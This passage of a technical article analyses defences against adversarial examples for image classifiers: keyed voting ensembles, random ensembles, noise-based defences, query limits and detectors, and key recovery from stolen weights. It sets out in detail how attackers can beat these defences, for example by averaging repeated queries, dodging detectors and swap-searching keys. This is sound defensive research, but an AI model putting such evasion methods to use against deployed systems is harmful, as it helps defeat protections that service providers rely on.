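| 9 | 95.56% | 86.97% | 94.59% | 93.56% |

### Working out the vote

Suppose an attacker has fooled the front-end model. For a wrong label to beat the right one among nine votes, at least four of the other eight networks must fail too. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of that is

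P = Σ C(8, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 4 to 8

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k networks fail. In an ensemble of three, only one of the other two has to fail, and the chance is 1 − (1 − p)². (Both are slight overestimates, because the networks that fail may pick different wrong labels and split their votes.)

| p | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 12% | 0.07% |
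| 0.1 | 19% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 5.6% |
| 0.26 | 45% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 64% |

The fourth row uses the rate at which adversarial images made with APGD-CE transferred between networks with different keys but the same block size in the 2022 tests. Adding networks reduces the risk very quickly if p is small, but barely helps if p is 0.5.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves in general that if an attack fools the members of a majority vote independently, the chance that the vote fails decreases exponentially with the number of members. A similar bound holds if their failures are weakly correlated.

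AprilPyone and Kiya's results show that the failures were not independent. With three networks, SPSA reduced accuracy from 94.46% to 83.69%, so it fooled the vote on about 11% of the pictures that the ensemble had labelled correctly. If failures were independent, this rate would imply a p of about 0.06, and nine networks would fail on fewer than one picture in a thousand, but SPSA fooled the nine-network vote on 8.90%.

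This is probably because some pictures are easy to push across the decision boundary in every network and others are hard. Suppose the change makes all nine networks misclassify one picture in ten, and only the front-end model misclassifies the rest. Each of the other eight networks then fails 10% of the time, and so does the vote, because they all fail on the same pictures. Adding more networks that fail on those pictures would not lower the rate.

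Correlated errors can even make a majority vote less accurate than its members. If three networks each fail on 20 out of 100 pictures, and every failure is shared by exactly two networks, then two networks fail on each of 30 pictures and the vote is wrong 30% of the time. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority vote can never have more than twice the average error of its members.

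### Attacking an ensemble through its own outputs

All this assumes that the attacker targets one network and relies on the same altered image to fool the others. An attacker who can see the ensemble's combined scores has no reason to do that, because the average of several networks' scores is also a function of the image. A query attack can lower that average step by step, as it would lower a single network's score.

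Iijima and colleagues ran this test in 2024. They trained four vision transformers on pictures shuffled in 16 × 16 blocks, each under its own key, and averaged the outputs. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| System | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyed network | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
| Four keyed networks, averaged | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
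| Five keyed networks, averaged | 98.29% | 98.23% | 1.68% |

Averaging almost completely removed the remaining effect of gradient attacks made without the keys, but gave almost no protection against query-based attacks. On ImageNet, Square Attack with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 cut the accuracy of the four-network average from 79.82% to 7.37%.

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, say that earlier keyed ensembles are not yet robust to black-box attacks on the ensemble itself. To address this, they average a random selection of the networks for each query.

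Low transfer between the members does not prevent an attacker from fooling them all at once. Suppose that N linear classifiers have unrelated weights, so that a step aimed at one has no effect on the others on average. If the attacker follows the average gradient, each classifier's score falls by roughly 1/√N as much as it would under a step aimed only at that classifier. With four classifiers, the effect on each is about half as large, so the attacker has to double the size of the change to compensate. With nine, the effect is about a third as large, and the attacker has to triple the change.

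Standard networks are fragile enough for the attacker to do this within the allowed budget. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) fooled an unprotected CIFAR-10 network with changes whose Euclidean length was about 0.11, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, which is 16 times as far. By this rough estimate, a defender would need well over a hundred unrelated networks to use up the attacker's budget. Real networks are neither linear nor unrelated, but the calculation shows why going from four networks to five made so little difference.

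### What voting adds and what hiding adds

The nine-model vote of 2020 held up against Square Attack, but the four-model average of 2024 collapsed. The most important difference is probably that users in 2020 saw only the front-end model's probabilities. The attacks therefore searched for images that fooled that one network, and none in the 2020 paper optimised against the vote.

Voting and hiding together hold off an attacker who follows the front-end model's probabilities, but each depends on the other. Hiding the other eight models would have been pointless if the front-end model alone had decided the label. The 2024 results suggest that combining networks adds very little if users can see the combined scores.

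A provider could also hide the scores of nine ordinary networks trained without keys. The keys are meant to make the nine networks differ. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test their ensemble without keys, so their results do not show how much the keys contributed.

The two studies also differ in other ways:

| | AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020 | Iijima and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Nine ResNet-18s | Four or five vision transformers |
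| Training | From scratch | Fine-tuned from a pre-trained model |
| Block size | 16 for one, 2 for the rest | 16 for all |
| Combination | Majority of labels | Average of outputs |
| Scores visible to the attacker | Front-end model only | Whole ensemble |
| Square Attack queries per picture | 2,000 | 5,000 in AutoAttack's standard version |

A majority vote over the networks' labels may be somewhat harder to attack than an average of their outputs, because one very confident network can shift the average substantially but has only one vote. To test this cleanly, one could repeat the same three attacks on the 2020 ensemble while showing the attacker the average of all nine outputs, but neither study includes this experiment.

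The choice of front-end model may also have made the defence look stronger than it was in the 2020 results. In AprilPyone and Kiya's October tests, a single network with 16 × 16 blocks labelled 76.22% of clean pictures correctly, while the ensemble labelled 95.56% correctly. If the front-end model was about as accurate as that single network, it was already wrong on at least a fifth of the pictures that the ensemble got right. NATTACK and Square stop when they find an error, so if they used the front-end model's prediction to judge success, they would have stopped on those pictures before making any useful change. AprilPyone and Kiya do not say which prediction the attacks used.

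This would also be a nuisance for honest users, who would see probabilities that contradict the label for about one picture in five.

Users still see the winning label, which is all that attacks such as HopSkipJump need. Such an attack would take more queries, but it would optimise directly against the vote. The 2020 tests did not include an attack of this kind.

### Ensembles without keys

Researchers were combining networks to defend against adversarial examples well before anyone gave each network a key. *ATHENA* (2020) describes nearly the same design as a keyed ensemble, but without secret keys. It trains many networks, each on images altered by a different transformation, and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. A single transformation worked against some attacks and failed against others, so the ensemble combined many weak defences in the hope that each would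 stop attacks that others missed.

Other methods train the networks to differ. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes ADP, which rewards networks for spreading their predictions in different ways, and GAL, which penalises them when their gradients point in similar directions. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that GAL does this because networks with similar gradients behave alike around an image and so share more adversarial examples. Using different keys may have a similar effect, but the training doesn't directly reward it.

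He and colleagues had already asked in 2017 whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and found that they did not. Their attackers knew everything about the system and put all the components into a single optimisation. They tested three combinations:

- One system used a general digit classifier together with specialists that each knew only some of the digits. The attack made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on the same wrong label for every test picture. This took changes 81.2% larger than an ordinary classifier needed, and the changes were still small.
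- Another combined three separate detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Evading all three raised the necessary distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, which people still could not see.
- A third compared the network's answers on the original picture, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. On CIFAR-10, evading the whole system took less distortion than fooling the network on the copy with fewer colours alone.

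The detectors also had many weaknesses in common. Images made to evade one detector evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

The attackers in He et al. could use gradients that a key would have hidden. Square Attack achieved the same result against Iijima's four keyed networks without gradients, because it could measure their combined output directly.

*RobustBlack* (2024) tested 14 black-box attacks on several defences and found that a pair combining a robust network with an ordinary one was vulnerable. The suggested reason is that these attacks often start from ordinary networks, like the one in the pair.

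In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) protect object detection by generating a new set of detectors from random noise for each video frame. They report that varying only the detectors' weights is not enough against physical attacks such as stickers on stop signs, so each detector also transforms the picture in its own random way. Because the detectors change with each frame, the finding does not carry over directly to a fixed set of keyed classifiers under query attack.

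## Making the answers to queries less useful

Averaging a fixed set of keyed networks did little to stop query attacks. Iijima and colleagues responded by changing which networks they average from one query to the next, so that the same picture can get different scores each time. Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples*, introduced this random ensemble, which works as follows:

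1. The provider trains N vision transformers, each on pictures shuffled in 16 × 16 blocks under its own key.
2. When a picture arrives, the system shuffles it under all N keys and runs each shuffled copy through the matching network.
3. The system picks S of the N outputs at random, where S is at least three.
4. It returns the average of those S outputs.

The provider holds all the keys. With four networks, each answer is the average of either three or four of them.

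### How random subsets mislead Square

Square Attack keeps a change to the image only if it lowers the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. But with a random ensemble, the margin can fall just because the system picked different networks.

Suppose the four networks give a picture margins of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and all have the same runner-up label, so that margins average in the same way as scores. The attacker then tries a square that lowers every network's margin by 0.05. The system can give five different answers before the change and five after it:

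| Networks averaged | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| All but the first | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| All but the second | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| All four | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| All but the third | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| All but the fourth | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The attacker should keep this square. But if the first answer left out the fourth network and the second answer left out the first network, the margin seems to rise from 0.40 to 0.55, and the attacker throws the square away. If all five answers are equally likely, the attacker makes this kind of mistake for 8 of the 25 possible pairs of answers, or 32% of the time. A square that raises every margin by 0.05 is mistaken for an improvement equally often.

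Square also compares each new margin with the lowest so far, without measuring the old picture again. After one lucky reading of 0.40, the attacker rejects this helpful square unless the system happens to leave out the fourth network again.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the 2023 test on CIFAR-10, Square succeeded on 98.43% of pictures against a fixed ensemble of four networks and on 22.21% against the random one. Iijima and colleagues ran all of AutoAttack in 2024, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

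| Dataset and system | Clean accuracy | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four networks, fixed | 98.27% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| CIFAR-10, four networks, random | 98.20% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| CIFAR-10, five networks, random | 98.23% | 80.08% | 79.85% |
| ImageNet, four networks, fixed | 79.82% | 7.37% | 7.37% |
| ImageNet, four networks, random | 79.75% | 67.01% | 66.33% |

Random selection is the only difference between the fixed and random ensembles of four, so it must account for the improvement. It also reduces clean accuracy very little, because the networks nearly always give the same answer on ordinary pictures.

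The test used AutoAttack's default version of Square, in which the attacker sends each altered picture once and trusts the answer. It therefore shows how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about the randomness or ignores it.

### The comparison with RobustBench

Iijima and colleagues also compared the random ensemble with the top five models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The best of these had AutoAttack scores of 71.07% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that their method outperforms conventional defences.

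These scores are not comparable. The ranked models have no secret key, so the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack had the correct gradients. Against the random ensemble, those attacks ran without the keys and had almost no effect, so the ensemble's AutoAttack score is essentially its score under Square, the remaining attack.

The random ensemble would not qualify for the ranking anyway. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, admits only classifiers that always give the same picture the same answer, have usable gradients and run no optimisation loop. It excludes other defences because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

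In a May 2026 copy of the ranking, the leader on CIFAR-10 is a very large convolutional network from 2024, a WideResNet-94-16, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also places first. The leader on ImageNet is a transformer trained with a method called MIMIR. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a step that suppresses small variations in the internal values of already robust networks, and reported higher AutoAttack scores. RobustBench lists their models at only 73.10% and 58.92%, presumably because Croce and colleagues look for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first.

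| System | Did the gradient attacks have everything? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leaders, May 2026 | Yes | 73.71% | 59.68% |
| MeanSparse, AutoAttack only | Yes | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Random ensemble of four | No, they lacked the keys | 76.29% | 66.33% |
| Random ensemble of four, APGD-CE only | Yes | 0.26% | not reported |

The last row is the fairest comparison for an attacker who knows everything. For an attacker who can only send queries, the fairest comparison would use the ranked models' accuracy under Square alone. That accuracy cannot be lower than their AutoAttack score, because AutoAttack includes Square, and it is probably a good deal higher, so the random ensemble's lead over them could easily disappear.

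The random ensemble is more accurate on clean pictures. Bunzel finds that it labels 98.20% of them correctly, compared with an average of 93.65% for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models. Part of this gap comes from pre-training, since the ensemble's transformers had already learned from a much larger collection of photographs.

### Sending the same picture many times

An attacker who knows about the random selection can send each picture several times and average the answers. Each answer is the average of all four networks plus an error that depends on which ones the system picked. Averaging k answers divides the variance of that error by k. If the system is equally likely to leave out any of the networks, the error has a mean of zero, so the attacker's average approaches the output of the fixed ensemble, which Square defeated, as k grows.

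*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average of any randomized classifier's answers is a deterministic classifier. It argues that a fair test has to attack this average, using enough samples to estimate it accurately, and notes that published tests typically used only about 10 to 30.

In the example above, the standard deviation is about 0.067 for a single answer and about 0.094 for the difference between two single answers, which is almost twice the real change of 0.05. If the attacker sends each picture ten times and averages the answers, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.030, and the attacker misjudges the helpful square about one time in twenty instead of one in three.

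With only four networks, the attacker does not even need to estimate. There are four ways to leave out one network and one way to use them all, so a picture has just five possible answers. The average of the five distinct answers is exactly the output of the fixed ensemble, here 0.50. An attacker who sends the picture until all five have appeared can calculate it without any error. This takes about 11 queries on average if the five answers are equally likely. If the system first chooses at random between three networks and four, it takes about 17. (Iijima and colleagues don't specify how the system makes this choice.)

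The attacker can also recover the output of each network separately. The four margins average 0.50, so they add up to 2.0. Without the first network, the other three average 0.60 and add up to 1.8, so the first network's margin is 0.2. The random ensemble therefore reveals more to a patient attacker than the fixed one, which always returns the overall average. Recovering the margins works only if the system returns scores with enough digits to tell the five answers apart.

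At 17 queries per picture, the 5,000 steps of AutoAttack's Square attack would take up to 85,000 queries, less than twice the limit that AprilPyone and Kiya set for SPSA in 2020.

None of Iijima and colleagues' three papers on the random ensemble reports an attack of this kind, so its success is a prediction. An altered picture that only just fools the average of all four networks may not fool every subset of three, so the attacker would have to continue until all five possible answers are wrong. In the 2023 test, APGD-CE succeeded on 99.90% of pictures when the attacker had all four keys, which shows that pictures that reliably fool the random ensemble exist within the budget. Square could probably find equally reliable ones from averaged answers, given its success against the fixed ensemble, but this is untested.

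Adding more networks would slow the attacker down. Five networks allow 10 subsets of three, 5 of four and 1 of five, or 16 possible answers. If the networks differ from one another as much as before, the variance of each answer rises by about 40%, so the attacker needs about 40% more repeats for the same precision. This is consistent with the modest improvement under the Square attack, from 76.50% to 80.08%. However, the provider has to run a fifth transformer for every query.

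Using smaller subsets would make the answers noisier. Picking one of the four networks at random would give answers with about eleven times the variance of the current scheme's, if that scheme picks each of its five subsets with equal probability. But the attacker would see each network's output directly, and clean accuracy would drop by about half a percentage point, to that of a single network.

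A provider could also make repeated queries useless by having the picture determine the subset, for example through a secret function of its pixel values, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. An attacker could get around this by changing one pixel value by 1/255 each time, which hardly affects any network's score but makes the system pick a new subset. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so the attacker would not run out of near-copies.

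### What averaging did to other randomised defences

Researchers have tested averaging against defences that add random noise to each query instead of choosing among keyed networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported that even a little noise neutralises most query attacks, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

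In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that this overestimates the protection from small noise, because an attacker can try larger changes. Their analysis shows that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the attacker's changes. When the two were equal, at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gradient-estimating attack called NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Attackers cannot enlarge their changes indefinitely, though. On undefended ImageNet networks, increasing the changes from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

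Qin and colleagues then let the attacker average several answers per picture while keeping the total at 10,000 queries. With noise of 0.02 and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the attack success rates were:

| Attack and dataset | One answer | Average of five | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| Square, ImageNet | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
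| NES, CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| NES, ImageNet | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |

Averaging helped Square considerably, even though it left the attack with a tenth as many steps. For NES on ImageNet, losing steps hurt more than the better measurements helped. The gains also shrank as the number of repeats grew, and Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect on their defence.

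Their theory gives a reason why some protection might remain. Averaging the answers removes the randomness but not the effect of the noise, so the attacker is attacking a smoothed version of the classifier, whose score for each picture is an average over noisy copies of it. The random ensemble lacks this protection because averaging its answers gives the ordinary fixed ensemble.

Later tests used many more queries. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, gave Square 10,000 steps and averaged 10 or 50 answers at each step, for a total of 100,000 or 500,000 queries per picture. They compared random noise with two other random changes: cropping the picture slightly and enlarging it again, and rotating it by up to 10 degrees. All their networks had been through adversarial training. With a budget of 12.75/255, robust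 accuracy was:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, average of 10 | ImageNet, average of 10 | CIFAR-10, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 32.2% | 9.8% | 36.1% |
| With random noise | 53.5% | 18.1% | 46.1% |
| With random cropping | 53.5% | 27.5% | 48.4% |
| With random rotation | 54.4% | 25.6% | 49.8% |

(The last column is for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, so it does not show how much the extra repeats helped the attacker.)

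The randomised systems stayed well ahead of the plain ones even when the attacker averaged 50 answers, which seems to contradict the prediction about the random ensemble. But much of the lead on CIFAR-10 is explained by how Ali and colleagues judged success, because their system combined 10 or 50 random versions of a picture before deciding on a label. When it used a single random version, robust accuracy against the average-of-50 attack fell to 37.4% for noise and 39.0% for rotation, barely above the 36.1% for adversarial training alone. For cropping it fell to 26.4%, which is worse than with no randomness. On ImageNet, in a smaller test with 200 pictures and averages of 10, most of the lead remained.

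A system that makes one random choice per query gives the attacker thousands of chances to get a wrong classification by luck. The random ensemble does this when it picks a subset of its models for each query, although its subsets probably differ less from one another than random crops do.

The other important difference is adversarial training. In Qin and colleagues' tests against attackers who adapted to the noise, Square's success rates were:

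| Network | CIFAR-10 without noise | CIFAR-10 with noise | ImageNet without noise | ImageNet with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% | 89.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 50.1% | 27.0% | 84.1% | 61.4% |

Noise reduced Square's success by about 10 percentage points on ordinary networks and about 23 on adversarially trained ones, which also received more noise because they tolerate it better. The keyed networks had no adversarial training, so they are closer to the ordinary ones in this respect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which breaks a series of published defences, similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that was not designed around it.

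Ali and colleagues also describe a dilemma raised by critics of randomised defences. If a network learns to give the same answer whatever the random choice, the randomness no longer hinders an attacker who has the weights, but if it doesn't, it makes more mistakes on clean pictures. They cite several papers that challenge such defences against attackers who have the weights, including a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues. For query attacks, they think the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile because robust accuracy rose by much more.

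The dilemma applies to the random ensemble too. Its clean accuracy is high because its subsets agree, and the more closely their scores agree, the less noise the attacker has to average out.

### Returning only labels, or altered scores

A provider can make queries less informative by returning labels without scores. This rules out the usual form of Square, which Qin et al. and Ali et al. both found to be the strongest attack on systems that randomise their inputs. Label-only attacks did worse in their comparisons.

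Combining the random ensemble with label-only answers would probably force an attacker to make considerably more queries. HopSkipJump, the label-only attack described earlier, works at the boundary between two labels, where the subsets are most likely to disagree. If the random choice reverses the label with probability q, the attacker's estimate of the direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q. Making up for this takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many queries, which is about 2.8 times as many at q = 0.2 and 6.3 times at q = 0.3. The binary search that finds the boundary is more easily disrupted, because one wrong label can send it to the wrong half of the interval. The attacker would have to repeat each query in the search and take the majority label. Iijima and colleagues did not test label-only answers.

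Rounding the scores is a milder option. In the four-pixel example, rounding to one decimal place makes the one-pixel-at-a-time measurement useless, because raising a pixel by 0.01 never changes the rounded score of 1.0. But an attacker who raises each pixel by 0.1 recovers the gradient exactly. Rounding also doesn't change the results of Square's comparisons, since its scores of 1.22, 0.34, 0.56, 1.00 and −0.1 keep their order. Rounding may work better on a real network that is almost certain of its answer, since the rounded confidence could stay at 100% through many small changes.

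Some defences deliberately alter the scores. Ali and colleagues discuss one from 2022, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which misdirects attacks that rely on the scores. It was effective against those attacks, but a 2023 paper by Nguyen and colleagues showed that label-only attacks defeat it, so Ali and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Nguyen and colleagues proposed adding noise to the network's internal values instead. In a small ImageNet test with 200 pictures and averages of 10, this noise gave 24.5% robust accuracy, compared with 18.5% for noise on the input and 31.5% for random cropping.

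Fixed changes to the picture can also weaken label-only attacks. According to Ali and colleagues, Sitawarin and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary resizing, cropping or rounding of pixel values before classification has this effect only while the attacker doesn't know about it. Sitawarin and colleagues' own attack first identifies which of these steps the system uses and then accounts for it. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length, not by the largest change to a pixel, and did not consider random changes.

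### Limiting and detecting queries

Limiting the number of queries does little for an undefended classifier. In Qin and colleagues' tests, successful Square attacks averaged 137 queries on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 77 on an ordinary ImageNet one. A limit low enough to stop them would also inconvenience many honest customers.

Query limits work better alongside a defence that already makes attacks need more queries. Successful attacks on the network that combined adversarial training with noise took an average of 1,171 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,306 on ImageNet. If a service using the random ensemble allowed 100 queries a day, an attacker who needed the full 5,000 steps would take 50 days if one answer per step were enough, and 850 days at 17 answers per step. The attacker can shorten this by opening more accounts or working with other people. If the classifier runs on a device that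 the attacker owns, the device itself would have to enforce the limit.

Providers can also look for query attacks in their records, because successive pictures in an attack are nearly identical, whereas honest customers mostly send unrelated ones. Several defences therefore compare each new picture with earlier ones and reject it if it is too similar. This complements random selection, because an attacker who averages answers to cancel the randomness sends exact repeats, which are the easiest pattern to find.

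Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long intervals between queries, which forces the provider to store and search a very long history. Feng and colleagues introduced a more direct way around detectors in 2023. According to Ali and colleagues, their attack sends only queries that the detector will not match with earlier ones. This restricts which images the attacker can send, and near-copies made to average out the ensemble's randomness are among the queries a detector is most likely to catch. Iijima and colleagues did not test the random ensemble together with a detector, so it is unknown how much this restriction would hinder an attacker.

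## Recovering the key from a stolen model

Query limits and detectors stop helping once someone has copied the network's weights, because the thief can run the network on their own computer as often as they like. The thief still lacks the key, and a gradient computed under a wrong key is nearly useless. But the thief can use the stolen network to find a better key.

### Scoring a guess

A keyed network labels pictures well only if they are scrambled in roughly the way it saw during training. The attacker can therefore test a guessed key by scrambling labelled pictures with it and measuring the network's accuracy. For pixels shuffled in 4 × 4 blocks on CIFAR-10, the correct key gives about 92% accuracy, while a useless one gives close to the 10% expected from guessing. Labelled pictures are easy to get, since CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are public.

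The key is not one of the model's parameters, as AprilPyone and Kiya point out, but the parameters carry information about the key because training fitted them to it.

An attacker can sometimes recover the key without searching for it. Kiya and colleagues added a key to a trained vision transformer by rearranging only its patch embedding, so anyone who has both the original and the keyed model can find the key by comparing them.

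### Random guessing and swapping

In 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya tested two ways of searching for a key on CIFAR-10, using 4 × 4 blocks that hold 48 values each.

The experiments included two versions of random guessing. In one, the attacker tests each key on a single picture, for up to 20,000 queries, and stops as soon as the network labels the picture correctly. This is a poor test because, with ten classes, a useless key gives the right label about one time in ten, so the search will usually stop after a handful of guesses. In the other version, the attacker has the model's weights and scores each key by its accuracy on a batch of pictures.

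Their other method improves one guess step by step:

1. Start with a random order of the 48 positions (for shuffling) or a random list of 24 zeros and 24 ones (for bit flipping and FFX).
2. Measure the network's accuracy on a batch of 128 pictures scrambled this way.
3. Swap two entries and measure again. Keep the swap if accuracy rises, and otherwise undo it.
4. Go through every pair of entries like this, ten times over.

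For example, suppose a block had only four values and the secret bit-flipping key was 1100, which inverts the first two. An attacker who starts with the guess 0011 has every position wrong. Swapping the first and third entries gives 1001, which has two positions right. If accuracy rises, the attacker keeps the swap. Swapping the second and fourth entries then gives the key, 1100.

After each search, AprilPyone and Kiya ran PGD with the best key found and a budget of 8/255. The attack success rates were:

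| How the attacker chose the key | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random guess | 3.30% | 4.64% | 1.96% |
| Random search, one picture | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random search, batch of pictures | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Swapping entries | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |

Random search was hardly better than a single guess. Swapping defeated bit flipping but barely affected shuffling. A variant that ran PGD on the scrambled image and then unscrambled the result with the estimated key gave similar figures, 78.22% for bit flipping and 3.87% for shuffling.

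The swap search also lets an attacker break bit flipping with much less computation than the defender needs to train a network under a new key. There are 1,128 pairs of entries, so ten rounds take 11,280 measurements, or about 1.4 million classifications. Training the network took 200 passes through 50,000 pictures, or 10 million classifications, each of which also needed a backward pass.

AprilPyone and Kiya reply that a key found for one model does not work on another, which is a fair point if every device has its own key. They also reply that the attack is possible only when the weights are available, but the stolen-model setting already assumes that the attacker has them. Their statement that nobody can extract the key from the model is hard to reconcile with their own result for bit flipping.

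### Why the number of keys overstates security

Bit flipping and FFX have the same number of position keys, yet the swap search succeeded against only one of them. The number of keys determines how long it would take to try them all. The swap search depends on whether a partly correct key scores better than a wrong one, which the number of keys does not determine. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces output as garbled as a key with half its bits wrong, so an attacker cannot tell when they are getting closer.

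Bit flipping gives the attacker a good start because a random guess is right at 24 of the 48 positions on average. From there, about a quarter of the swaps that change the guess correct two positions at once, and twelve such swaps reach the true key.

With shuffling, a random guess puts only one of the 48 values in its correct place on average. At most 48 of the 1,128 possible swaps put another value where it belongs, and the attacker needs about 44 correct swaps. The search may also discard a correct swap, because accuracy on 128 pictures can only change in steps of about 0.8 percentage points, and correcting one value in 48 may not change a single label.

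This makes the shuffling result weak evidence of security. An attacker with the weights could use thousands of pictures, restart from many guesses, or score each key by the network's confidence in the right label, which responds to much smaller improvements in the guessed key than accuracy does. AprilPyone and Kiya tested none of these. Rusu and colleagues later broke the same kind of shuffling without looking for the key.

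The FFX result is harder to interpret. A value that the attacker wrongly encrypts becomes an arbitrary number, which disturbs the network more than an inverted value does, so accuracy may stay near chance until almost every position is right. The password probably matters too. If AprilPyone and Kiya's attacker used a different password, the lookup table was wrong and no choice of positions would have scrambled the pictures properly. Even if the search found a good key, the attack might have failed, because PGD cannot pass gradients through a lookup table. The paper reports how well PGD did with the estimated keys, but not how close those keys were to the true ones.

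### The small blocks in the voting ensemble

The nine-network ensemble in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* is more exposed to this kind of search than a single network with 4 × 4 blocks. Eight of its nine networks use 2 × 2 blocks, and each of those networks has only about 4.8 × 10⁸ possible keys.

An attacker who had to guess all eight keys together would face about 3 × 10⁶⁹ combinations. But an attacker who has stolen the weights can run each network alone and score its key separately. The numbers of possible keys are then added rather than multiplied, so the search takes at most 3.8 × 10⁹ guesses. The attacker doesn't need all eight keys, because five networks are a majority of nine. The front-end network's 16 × 16 blocks allow a vast number of keys, but they don't make this attack harder because the attacker can leave that network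 alone.

Suppose the attacker's computer classifies 10,000 small pictures a second. Testing every possible key for one network, with ten pictures per key, would take about five and a half days. Doing this for all five networks would take about four weeks. On average, the attacker would find the keys in half that time.

The swap search should be far quicker. The 12 values in a block form only 66 pairs, so ten rounds with 128 pictures would take about eight seconds at the same speed. The attacker could restart the search a thousand times in under two and a half hours.

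A nearly correct key probably helps an attacker as well. A 2 × 2 block has four red, four green and four blue values, and values of the same colour tend to be similar when they are so close together. Swapping two red values should therefore do much less harm than swapping a red value with a blue one. There are only 34,650 ways to arrange the three colours, so a random search would soon find a key with all the colours in the right places. Swapping values within each colour could then put those values in the right order.

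These are estimates. The 2020 paper tested the ensemble only against query attacks, so nobody has reported how well it resists an attacker who has stolen the model. Using 4 × 4 blocks throughout would make it infeasible to try every key, but would reduce clean accuracy by more than two percentage points.

### A key hidden in the activations

Some defences put the key inside the network itself. Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), in *The Taboo Trap*, make certain internal behaviour forbidden and treat any picture that causes it as adversarial. In their main version:

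1. The defender runs the training pictures through the network and records the largest activation in each layer for each picture.
2. The defender sets a limit α for each layer, at a chosen percentile of those values.
3. The network trains further with a penalty for every activation above its limit.
4. In use, the system raises an alarm if any activation exceeds its limit.

If the usual loss is L, the network now minimises

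L + λ × (number of activations above their limits)

where λ sets how heavily training punishes a violation. The key is the choice of rule, meaning which activations the system watches and which ranges it allows. One of the rules they tried allows only values from 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. The check costs almost nothing to run, and the defence was meant for cheap devices.

The defence by Shumailov and colleagues was not meant to stop strong attacks. On a small digit classifier with three different rules, it caught 94% to 98% of pictures made with a single gradient step, 61% to 94% of those made with PGD, and at most 12% of those made with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works. Shumailov and colleagues expect that an attacker with full access could work out the rule by feeding in various inputs. They propose changing the key, for instance by selling one version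 to the mass market and another to industry.

In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested whether an attacker with access to a network's internals could recover the key of one such defence. The defence was probably the Taboo Trap, the only keyed defence on the reading list for Pasquini's related student project at the University of Innsbruck, *Exploring the difficulty of hiding keys in neural networks*. The researchers extracted secret key bits from several models trained on several datasets, for both the original defence and their own extensions of it, with what they call "relatively limited" effort.

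Such a leak is unsurprising because training the Taboo Trap pushes the activations into the allowed ranges. An attacker can run ordinary pictures through the stolen network and plot the values in each layer. A layer whose values stop abruptly at some point suggests a limit there, and a layer with almost no values between 1 and 2 suggests a forbidden range. This method is plausible, but Kupek and colleagues may have used a different one. The result does not carry over directly to pixel shuffling, because that key describes how the picture is changed before it reaches the network.

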